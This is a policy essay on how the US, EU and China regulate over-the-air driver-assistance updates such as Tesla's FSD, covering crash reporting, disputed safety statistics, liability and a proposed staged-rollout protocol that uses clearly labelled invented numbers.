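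The notice added driver assistance functions, sensors and the operating system to the "main technical parameters", the official description of a car model. It isn't obvious how to classify the red-light update. The maker has replaced a neural network, but the car has the same cameras and offers the same function, so the official description might not change. If so, a largely new driving system could require only a filing, while a small change to a listed component would need a permit.

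The notice also requires the maker to get the owner's confirmation before installing any update. The maker must first explain the update's purpose, what will change, how long it takes and which functions won't work during installation. An early access user in China therefore has a right to refuse each version, at least on paper. The market regulator inspects updates partly to stop makers from using them to hide defects. NHTSA insists on recall notices for over-the-air repairs for the same reason.

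The notice sets no penalties of its own. Under the general rules, a maker that fails to file information or a recall plan, and still doesn't comply after being ordered to, faces a fine of 50,000 to 200,000 yuan (at most about $28,000), which is too small to deter a large carmaker. A maker that doesn't cooperate with a defect investigation risks much more, because it can be fined up to a million yuan and, in severe cases, lose its licence.

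### The Xiaomi crash and the April meeting

On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7, an electric saloon, crashed on a Chinese highway and killed three people. According to Xiaomi, the car was travelling at 116 km/h with driver assistance on when it approached a stretch closed for roadworks. The system detected an obstacle and warned the driver, who took over, but seconds later the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h.

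In April, China's industry ministry called carmakers to a meeting. Media reports, relayed in ETSC's *China bans public beta testing of automated driving systems* (2025), said that officials had barred carmakers from testing on customers' cars or sending those cars updates without approval, and had banned terms such as "autonomous driving" from advertisements for driver assistance. In its own short statement, the ministry was milder. It told carmakers to test their systems thoroughly, define the systems' limits, inform users and avoid exaggerated advertising, but did not mention a ban on beta tests.

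The reported ban is also stricter than the February notice, under which many updates need only a filing. Officials may well have said what the press reported, and a carmaker that needs the ministry's permits has good reason to obey a spoken instruction. But the ministry hasn't published the instruction, so nobody can check its exact terms, including whether it covers a small repair. The notice came a month before the crash, so the crash can't explain it, though it probably explains why officials were so firm at the meeting.

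The authorities have also used the recall rules. In September 2025 Xiaomi recalled nearly 117,000 SU7s because their highway assistance might not recognise or respond properly to some extreme situations. The company fixed the problem with an over-the-air update.

Tesla planned a limited trial of FSD in China from 17 March to 16 April 2025 but put it on hold several days before the Xiaomi crash. Claims Journal reports that Tesla began sending the software to some cars there on 4 December 2026. Musk had said the day before that he expected approval in China during December, so this first wave may rest on a narrower permission than that approval. A ban on public beta testing wouldn't rule out such a wave, because a maker can also release finished, approved software in stages.

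### A mandatory standard

In August 2025 the two agencies drafted a further notice on driver assistance and updates, which called on carmakers to monitor drivers, according to Trivium China's *SAMR, MIIT draft notice on ADAS safety and OTA* (2025). In September the ministry published a more detailed draft mandatory standard for level 2 systems, which Li (2025) describes in *Draft standards for driver assistance tech a milestone*. Under the draft, the car must detect when drivers take their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road. If they do so repeatedly, or the car has to bring itself to safety because they don't respond, the system must stay off for at least 30 minutes. The maker must also state the speeds and types of road the system is for and prevent anyone from switching it on outside those conditions.

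China approved the final standard, GB 47955-2026, on 27 June 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reports that about 70% of new passenger cars in China already have level 2 systems. More than 30% have the kind that follows a navigation route, which is the closest Chinese equivalent to FSD. The standard sets separate requirements for these route-following systems and for simpler ones that stay in one lane or change lanes.

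Chinese authorities will judge a system by track tests, road tests and a review of the maker's documents, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined driver assistance systems in intelligent connected* (2026). The ministry says, in a statement reproduced in 东方财富网's *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), that the Chinese standard is more detailed than UN Regulation 171 on where a system may operate and how it checks the driver, and adds track scenarios with fixed conditions for passing.

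Tests under fixed conditions can catch faults that the old and new versions share, which canary releases miss. A car that goes through a red light on the test track fails even if the previous version did the same. But a maker can tune its software to known scenarios, so a pass is weaker evidence of how the car will handle an unusual junction that wasn't in the test.

China will regulate level 3 and level 4 systems separately under a mandatory standard that takes effect on 1 July 2027 (Chi, 2026, *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*). A Chinese maker will therefore face written safety requirements at either level, whereas in the United States the requirements depend much more on the system's level.

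The table compares what happens to the red-light update in each place.

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom must the maker tell first? | Nobody | The approval authority, if the update affects an approved system; also the owner | Both agencies and the owner |
| Who must approve it? | Nobody | The approval authority, if the update affects an approved system | The ministry, if the main parameters change; the owner must confirm |
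| Who can stop it later? | The maker, or NHTSA through a recall | The maker or the authorities | The maker or the authorities |

### Who pays when an update causes a crash?

Courts also influence what makers release, because a maker that expects to pay for crashes has a reason to test more. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle. Two people who had not agreed to any risk from Autopilot were standing beside the vehicle. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, was killed, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

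The jury held the driver, McGee, 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla blamed McGee, who had admitted his mistake and had his foot on the accelerator, and said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

The case concerned an established product, not an early release, and one jury's verdict doesn't bind the next. But it shows that a driver's promise to supervise may not protect the maker when a bystander sues. Elish worried that the nearest human would absorb all the blame, but this jury assigned the driver most of it, not all.

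In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the old rules, a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale, which gave it a strong defence if a later update caused the crash. The new directive removes that defence if the defect comes from an update under the maker's control, or from the maker's failure to supply an update the product needs to stay safe.

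A car that went on sale earlier normally stays under the old rules. But if an update substantially modifies a product, the directive's preamble treats it as new from that moment. A lawyer could argue that replacing the whole driving network substantially modifies a car from 2024, and courts will have to decide whether it does.

Makers can still defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under their control, although member states have some freedom to remove this defence. A maker can't rely on its own failure to look for the defect. A fault that occurs once every 5 million miles could easily stay hidden during a two-week first wave, but the maker would have trouble calling it undiscoverable, because a few more weeks of driving would probably have revealed it.

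The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume the product was defective if the maker refuses. Without such an order, an injured cyclist couldn't find out what the car's software had detected. Compensation still comes only after the injury, and a lawsuit can take years, so liability is better at encouraging makers to be careful than at stopping a bad build that is already on the road.

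### What does prior approval cost?

An authority that reviews every update delays good updates as well as bad ones. Suppose 500,000 cars each drive 30 assisted miles a day, and a repair would prevent one serious crash every 50 million miles. If the authority takes 30 days to approve the repair, the delay leads to about nine serious crashes.

A faulty build that adds crashes at the same rate would also cause about nine in 30 days. If the maker would notice and withdraw it by then anyway, the review prevents as many crashes as it causes only if it stops one faulty build for every good repair it delays. Few makers release faulty builds that often. But Tesla's cars rolled through stop signs for fifteen months before the company agreed to a recall. At this hypothetical rate, a fault that lasted fifteen months would cause about 135 crashes, and a review would be worth the delay if it stopped one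 such build for every fifteen repairs it delayed.

The delay also matters less if the manufacturer can make the cars safe without new software. It can switch the feature off or return to the previous, already approved version, as Tesla did after releasing version 10.3. Owners then lose a convenience for a month instead of driving with a dangerous fault. This doesn't work when the fault is in something the car needs, such as its brakes, or when every approved version has the same fault and owners would drive worse without the system. Any approval scheme therefore needs a faster procedure for urgent repairs.

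Approval and staging also catch different faults. A first wave of customers might come across an error that happens once in several million miles, which RDW's test drivers were unlikely to find however long they took. But no first wave would have led Tesla to reduce the 50% speed setting, because it worked exactly as Tesla intended and some drivers presumably liked it. Governments had to object to it, as they did to rolling stops, which were also intended. An authority checking the software against traffic law would probably have refused rolling stops immediately.

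Prior approval is most useful for deciding what a system may do and how it must monitor its driver. It is much less useful for finding rare faults in a particular build. China therefore makes a sensible distinction between updates that need a permit and updates that need only a filing, as long as replacing the driving network counts as a major change that needs a permit.

FSD reached European customers five and a half years after the first American ones. Europeans never had the early versions that braked for no reason or rolled through stop signs, but if supervised FSD is now as safe as Tesla claims, they also missed some of the benefit. European regulators could wait partly because the United States had allowed those early versions on its roads. Tesla developed the software it brought to RDW partly with the help of American customers, who used it around other people who hadn't agreed to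 take part.

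## What should be monitored and disclosed during a rollout?

Since 2021, NHTSA has required Tesla to report some of its cars' crashes under a Standing General Order, which now applies to 106 companies. But when Tesla sent version 15 to its first customers, it didn't have to tell any American authority how many cars had the software, how far they drove or how often their drivers took over.

### Which crashes count

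Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a maker must report a crash on a public road if its level 2 system was on at any time in the last 30 seconds before impact and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or involved a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user. The report is due within five days of the maker learning of the crash.

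Makers of level 3 to 5 systems must also report crashes in which a vehicle is towed away, and must report many milder crashes monthly. NHTSA dropped the tow-away requirement for level 2 systems in 2025, according to its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. It also replaced a one-day deadline for the worst crashes with the five-day one, because its staff often didn't follow up for several days. The longer deadline probably does little harm. Losing the tow-away reports matters more for monitoring a rollout, because tow-aways are more common than airbag crashes and would show a change sooner.

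A maker has to report only the crashes it knows about. Consumer Reports (2026) told NHTSA that Ford learned of one fatal crash involving BlueCruise two weeks afterward, from a social media post, and of another after a month, when federal investigators contacted it. Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system but hadn't designed them to send crash data. Consumer Reports wants any maker that can receive such data to have a duty to look for crashes. NHTSA kept its rule and pointed out in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that information from any source counts, including press reports and complaints. But a maker can still miss a crash if nobody writes about it or complains.

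The maker can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the software version, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Anyone trying to judge an update would most need the software version and the written account.

### The July figures

Lambert (2026) writes in *Tesla's record month* that Tesla reported 236 driver-assistance crashes for July 2026, its highest monthly total up to then. The total had been 135 in March, 207 in May and 209 in June. These figures include Autopilot and FSD. Four of the July crashes were fatal, and Tesla withheld all three confidential parts of each report. Lambert worked out what had happened by matching the remaining facts to public reports.

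In one of the four, in Maryland, a Tesla turning left failed to give way to an oncoming motorcycle, according to the state police. Both people on the motorcycle and a passenger in the Tesla died. Tesla's report confirms that driver assistance was engaged, but under NHTSA's definition that means only that it was on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash, so the software or the driver could have made the turn. The written account might show which, but it isn't public.

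Crashes rose 75% between March and July, but the crash rate could have risen or fallen, depending on mileage. If Tesla's customers drove twice as many assisted miles in July as in March, the rate per mile fell by about 13%, but if they drove only 50% more, it rose by about 17%.

Comparing two software versions is harder still, because it requires the miles driven on each. Suppose an old version was in use during 40 crashes and a new one during 10. If the old version covered 400 million miles and the new one 50 million, the new version crashed twice as often per mile. Without those mileages, the new version would look safer because it had fewer crashes. Makers don't have to report miles, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that the counts aren't adjusted for distance or number of cars.

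Several people who commented on the order in 2026 asked for more data. NHTSA replied that the order is an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects, that it isn't currently designed for comparing systems on equal terms, and that adding mileage would increase the burden on companies. The agency can ask for mileage when it investigates, as it did in the traffic-violation case. The burden is a weak objection for a company like Tesla, which already counts its FSD miles and tracks which version each car has. A monthly table of miles by version would add little to the labor cost of all the present reports, which NHTSA estimates at about $2.4 million a year, or roughly $22,000 per company.

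### Is FSD ten times safer than a human driver?

Outsiders can't calculate a crash rate, so they depend on the one Tesla publishes. In July 2025, Tesla's finance chief said a car using FSD was ten times safer. Tesla revised its method that November and now claims it is about seven times safer.

A Reuters investigation in May 2026, republished by Carrier Management (2026), found that the original figure compared different kinds of crash. Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag inflated for its own cars, but for the rest of the country it counted crashes after which a vehicle was towed, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. Tesla could have used airbag crashes for both, since the federal data included them. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, redid the comparison that way and found that Teslas using driver assistance went about three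 times as far between crashes as the average car, not ten times.

Benedetti doesn't conclude that FSD is three times safer, because the comparison has other flaws. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 for the average American car, and newer cars of every make have more equipment that prevents crashes. Tesla's customers also use FSD mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile.

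The table uses invented numbers for crashes per billion miles to show how such flaws add up. I chose the first two rows to match the ratios Reuters reported, but the effects of car age and road type are guesses.

| What the comparison counts | Ordinary driving | Driving with FSD | Apparent advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tow-aways for ordinary cars, airbag crashes for FSD | 1,500 | 150 | 10 times |
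| Airbag crashes for both | 450 | 150 | 3 times |
| Airbag crashes, with cars of the same age | 300 | 150 | 2 times |
| Airbag crashes, with cars of the same age on the same roads | 150 | 150 | None |

The real corrections could be larger, or they could be small enough that FSD would keep some of its advantage. Only Tesla has the data to find out, and it publishes totals without the underlying crash records.

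The revised method excludes Autopilot, which had inflated the earlier figure because people use it on highways. But Tesla still compares airbag crashes with tow-away crashes. If that still inflates the result threefold, the claimed sevenfold advantage falls to a little over twofold, even before correcting for the age of the cars or the type of road.

Tesla also counts a crash only if FSD was on within the five seconds before it, compared with 30 seconds for NHTSA. Tesla's count therefore leaves out a crash if the driver took over six seconds earlier to escape the software's mistake. But NHTSA's window includes a crash 25 seconds after the driver switched FSD off, which may be the driver's fault alone. A long window makes sense for finding defects, and a short one is defensible for calculating a crash rate. Tesla could publish figures for both windows so readers can see how much the choice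 matters.

Even a perfect comparison would cover only supervised driving, so it wouldn't show that an owner can safely stop watching the road. But Musk told shareholders in November 2025 that Tesla was almost comfortable letting people text and drive, depending on the safety statistics.

Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal made many of these points to NHTSA in a letter of 16 June 2026 (U.S. Senate, 2026). They added that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it, so the worst crashes may be missing from Tesla's figures. They asked whether NHTSA had checked Tesla's claims and requested the data behind them. They also asked why NHTSA lets Tesla redact "all details" of its crashes. That phrase overstates the problem, because the order lets Tesla withhold only three parts of each report.

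Tesla didn't answer Reuters' detailed questions or comment on the letter. NHTSA said it was reviewing the letter, according to Kirkham (2026), in *US senators ask for review of Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data*. NHTSA had earlier referred Reuters to the Federal Trade Commission, which declined to comment. In its May notice, NHTSA had already rejected two of the senators' main requests before they made them. It declined to require mileage or reports of near misses, and said marketing claims were beyond the scope of the order. So neither agency has publicly taken on checking the figure, which Kirkham reports Tesla has also shown to European regulators.

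Waymo compares its robotaxis with human drivers in the same cities, adjusts for the types of road and neighborhood, and counts the same kinds of crash for both. It publishes the results in peer-reviewed journals and explains their weaknesses. Waymo has an easier task, since it runs its own cars and no driver can switch the software off at a difficult junction. But Tesla could at least compare the same kinds of crash, on similar roads, in cars of similar age.

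### Is version 15 twenty-five times better?

Tesla claims that version 15 cuts critical interventions by a factor of 25, but as Faisal notes, it hasn't published the underlying rate. It also hasn't said what makes an intervention critical, and that definition could account for most of the claimed improvement. Suppose drivers take over 500 times per million miles with both versions. If Tesla counts all 500 as critical for the old version, but for the new one counts only the 20 that would have ended in a crash according to a simulation, it can report a 25-fold improvement even though the software is no better. There is no evidence that Tesla did this, but it could rule out the possibility by publishing one definition and applying it to both versions.

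The figure may also depend on where the data came from. Tesla announced it on the day the first customers got the software, so the data can't have come from their driving. It must have come from employees, robotaxis, simulations or some mixture.

Electrek's estimate of 50,000 miles between critical interventions, even if right, doesn't show that the car can drive safely without a supervisor. Americans have a reported crash about once every 530,000 miles, by the figures Kalra and Paddock used. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because many critical interventions prevent something less than a crash and people don't report every crash. Still, software that needs a critical intervention every 50,000 miles could easily crash more often than a person if nobody intervened.

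Tesla could publish better numbers. Former employees who labelled video for training told Reuters that two large screens in their Utah office displayed the miles between interventions. One said the figure went "up and down like the stock market". They also said that each update improved some behaviors and worsened others. These employees saw only the clips managers assigned them, which probably overrepresented faults. But if they are right about the updates, a single average is a poor basis for deciding whether to release an update.

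### A model protocol

A carmaker could run a rollout much more openly by combining existing practices. It would start with a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the new version is safe enough to release. UL 4600, a 2020 American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, is built around such a case. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements with set limits. For example, if the safety case claims that the car stops reliably at red lights, the maker counts how often it doesn't. A count above the limit shows that the claim was wrong, even if nobody has crashed. For a level 2 system, the case also needs claims about the driver, such as how quickly people react when the car makes a mistake.

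The maker would then base the size and length of each stage on the number of miles it needs, and write down in advance which results will stop the rollout. The closest model for this is how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles medical devices that use AI. Under guidance the agency finalised in December 2024, a company can submit a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan describes the changes, explains how the company will test and release them, and assesses the risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

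In cars, this would let an authority approve the procedure once instead of reviewing every build. An approved plan could cover retraining the network that recognizes traffic lights, but it probably shouldn't cover replacing the whole driving network, as Tesla did for version 15, because nobody could have described that change well enough in advance. NHTSA has no power to approve level 2 software before release, so an American carmaker would have to adopt such a plan voluntarily unless Congress changed the law.

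UN Regulation 156's rollback rule applies only when an update fails to install, so the manufacturer should also test rolling back an installed update. It should do this on employees' cars before any customer gets the new version, and keep the old version available until the last stage of the rollout ends.

Drug trials offer a model for independent review. Many large trials have a monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians, who review the results during the trial and can recommend stopping it. A carmaker's committee would see crash recordings and records of drivers taking over from the system, and its members should have no stake in the release date. The company would still decide whether to proceed, but it would have to publish its reasons if it overruled the committee.

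UN Regulation 171 requires makers of level 2 systems to monitor them after sale, notify the approval authority of serious incidents and report on performance at least once a year. But a yearly report is too slow for a two-month rollout, and a report to the authority doesn't inform the public. At the end of each stage, the maker should publish the number of crashes, miles driven and driver takeovers for each version.

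### Running an update through it

Suppose a carmaker with 500,000 cars has retrained the part of its level 2 system that handles traffic lights. Each car drives 30 assisted miles a day. With the old version, the cars make one dangerous error every 10,000 miles, enter a junction on red once every 200,000 miles and have one serious crash every 2 million miles. These numbers and the limits in the table are invented.

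| Stage | Cars | Length | Miles | Serious crashes expected at the old rate | The maker pauses at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained employees | 500 | 14 days | 210,000 | 0.1 | 30 dangerous errors or 1 serious crash |
| First customers, chosen at random | 2,000 | 14 days | 840,000 | 0.4 | 100 dangerous errors, 9 red lights or 2 serious crashes |
| Larger random group | 20,000 | 30 days | 18 million | 9 | 15 serious crashes |
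| All cars | 500,000 | Ongoing | 15 million a day | 7.5 a day | 70 serious crashes in a week |

The limit of 30 errors in the first stage would have about a 4% chance of stopping a version that is no worse than the old one, and about a 98% chance of stopping one that makes twice as many errors. At every stage, the maker also pauses the rollout after any death or any error too sudden for an attentive driver to correct.

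The employees record 18 dangerous errors in their two weeks, so the update goes to the first customers. By the ninth evening, the customers' cars have made 45 dangerous errors, fewer than the 54 that the old version would have made. But nine cars have run a red light, which the old version would have done about three times over the same distance. The maker pauses the rollout and returns the 2,000 cars to the old version overnight.

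If the maker had looked only at the total, it would have seen an improvement and carried on. At a rate of one every 60,000 miles, the full fleet would have run about 250 red lights a day, up from 75 before the update. An estimate from nine events could be wrong by a factor of about two, but the committee doesn't need a precise rate. Its members watch the recordings and find that most of the cars had mistaken a green arrow for a green light in their own lane. The engineers retrain the network and start the rollout again with the employees, because the new build hasn't been on the road yet.

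The second attempt passes the first two stages. In the third, the cars have 11 serious crashes, below the limit of 15. The cabin cameras also show that drivers look away for long periods 10% more often in the fourth week than in the first, below the 25% limit the maker had set. The maker therefore releases the update to everyone and keeps monitoring.

The maker should claim little when it publishes the result. Eleven crashes, compared with about nine expected from the old version, are no sign of a problem, but a version with double the old crash rate would still have 11 or fewer about 5% of the time. The maker should also publish the failed first attempt and the reason it failed. Otherwise, outsiders would not learn that the protocol had caught a fault, and the public record would again contain only the faults that got through.

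Fixed limits will sometimes pause a good version. If the maker tracks ten indicators, and each has a 3% chance of pausing a good version, about a quarter of good versions will exceed at least one limit. Pauses therefore have to be routine and short. The maker can check the totals every evening without adding to these false alarms, because each limit applies to the count for the whole stage.

### Trade secrets and privacy

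Carmakers may object that rivals could learn from what they publish. That is a fair reason to withhold details of how a network works, which some written accounts of crashes might reveal, but not the version number, which owners can read on the car's screen and tracking sites already collect. Consumer Reports argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential. The order requires companies to keep their confidentiality requests narrow, so NHTSA could reject broad ones without changing the rules.

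Sharing some safety information with rivals would also benefit everyone else. Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Benefit*, point out that a dangerous junction is dangerous for every company's cars, so a company that keeps one secret makes its rivals' tests riskier. They draw a comparison with the FDA's public database of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices, which competitors can also read. Their paper is about driverless car tests, but a confusing traffic light is just as much of a problem for a level 2 system.

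They also see shared data as a partial substitute for the consent of people on the street. When researchers test emergency treatments on unconscious patients, who can't consent, US rules require them to consult the community and publish the results afterwards. Publishing a rollout's results would let a cyclist and her city council judge whether the risk had been worth taking, although it wouldn't give her a choice about taking it.

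Public disclosure could discourage makers from looking for faults or admitting them. A company that has to announce every near miss may record fewer. One solution is to publish totals and serious crashes, while companies share recordings of near misses confidentially through a trusted body. Goedicke and colleagues propose such a body, drawing on a US aviation programme for sharing safety data.

Publishing details of individual crashes threatens privacy more than publishing totals. NHTSA removes the exact day and the last six characters of the vehicle's identification number from its public files, but Lambert could match reports to named victims anyway. That was useful journalism, but it shows that removing those details gives people little protection. A table of miles and crashes by version wouldn't identify anyone, except perhaps in the smallest stage, whose figures the maker could combine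 with those of the next stage. Recordings of drivers and passers-by should go only to the committee.

### Slower fixes and misleading counts

The protocol takes at least 58 days, and most owners go without the benefit of a good update during that time. If the update would prevent one serious crash every 50 million miles, the delay means about 17 serious crashes across the fleet that it would have prevented. But if the maker skipped the stages and released an update that doubled the crash rate, it would cause as many extra crashes in less than two and a half days.

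Urgent repairs need a faster rollout when the maker can't switch the feature off or restore the old version. A small correction could pass through the first two stages in a few days if the approved plan allowed it. The maker would then have to keep monitoring after the wide release and accept a higher risk that the repair itself is faulty.

Raw crash counts can mislead even when the maker also publishes miles driven. NHTSA warns that companies whose cars send detailed data may report more crashes because they know about more of them. Ranking makers by these counts would make those that monitor crashes most closely look worse. To prevent this, makers should give early builds only to cars that can report a crash automatically, and they should all use the same definitions.

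A severe crash can still stop the car from sending data, as the senators noted. In the early stages, the maker can have each of the 2,000 cars send a short signal every day and call the owner if one doesn't arrive. Usually the car will be in an underground garage, but until the maker knows that, it shouldn't count the missing day as crash-free.
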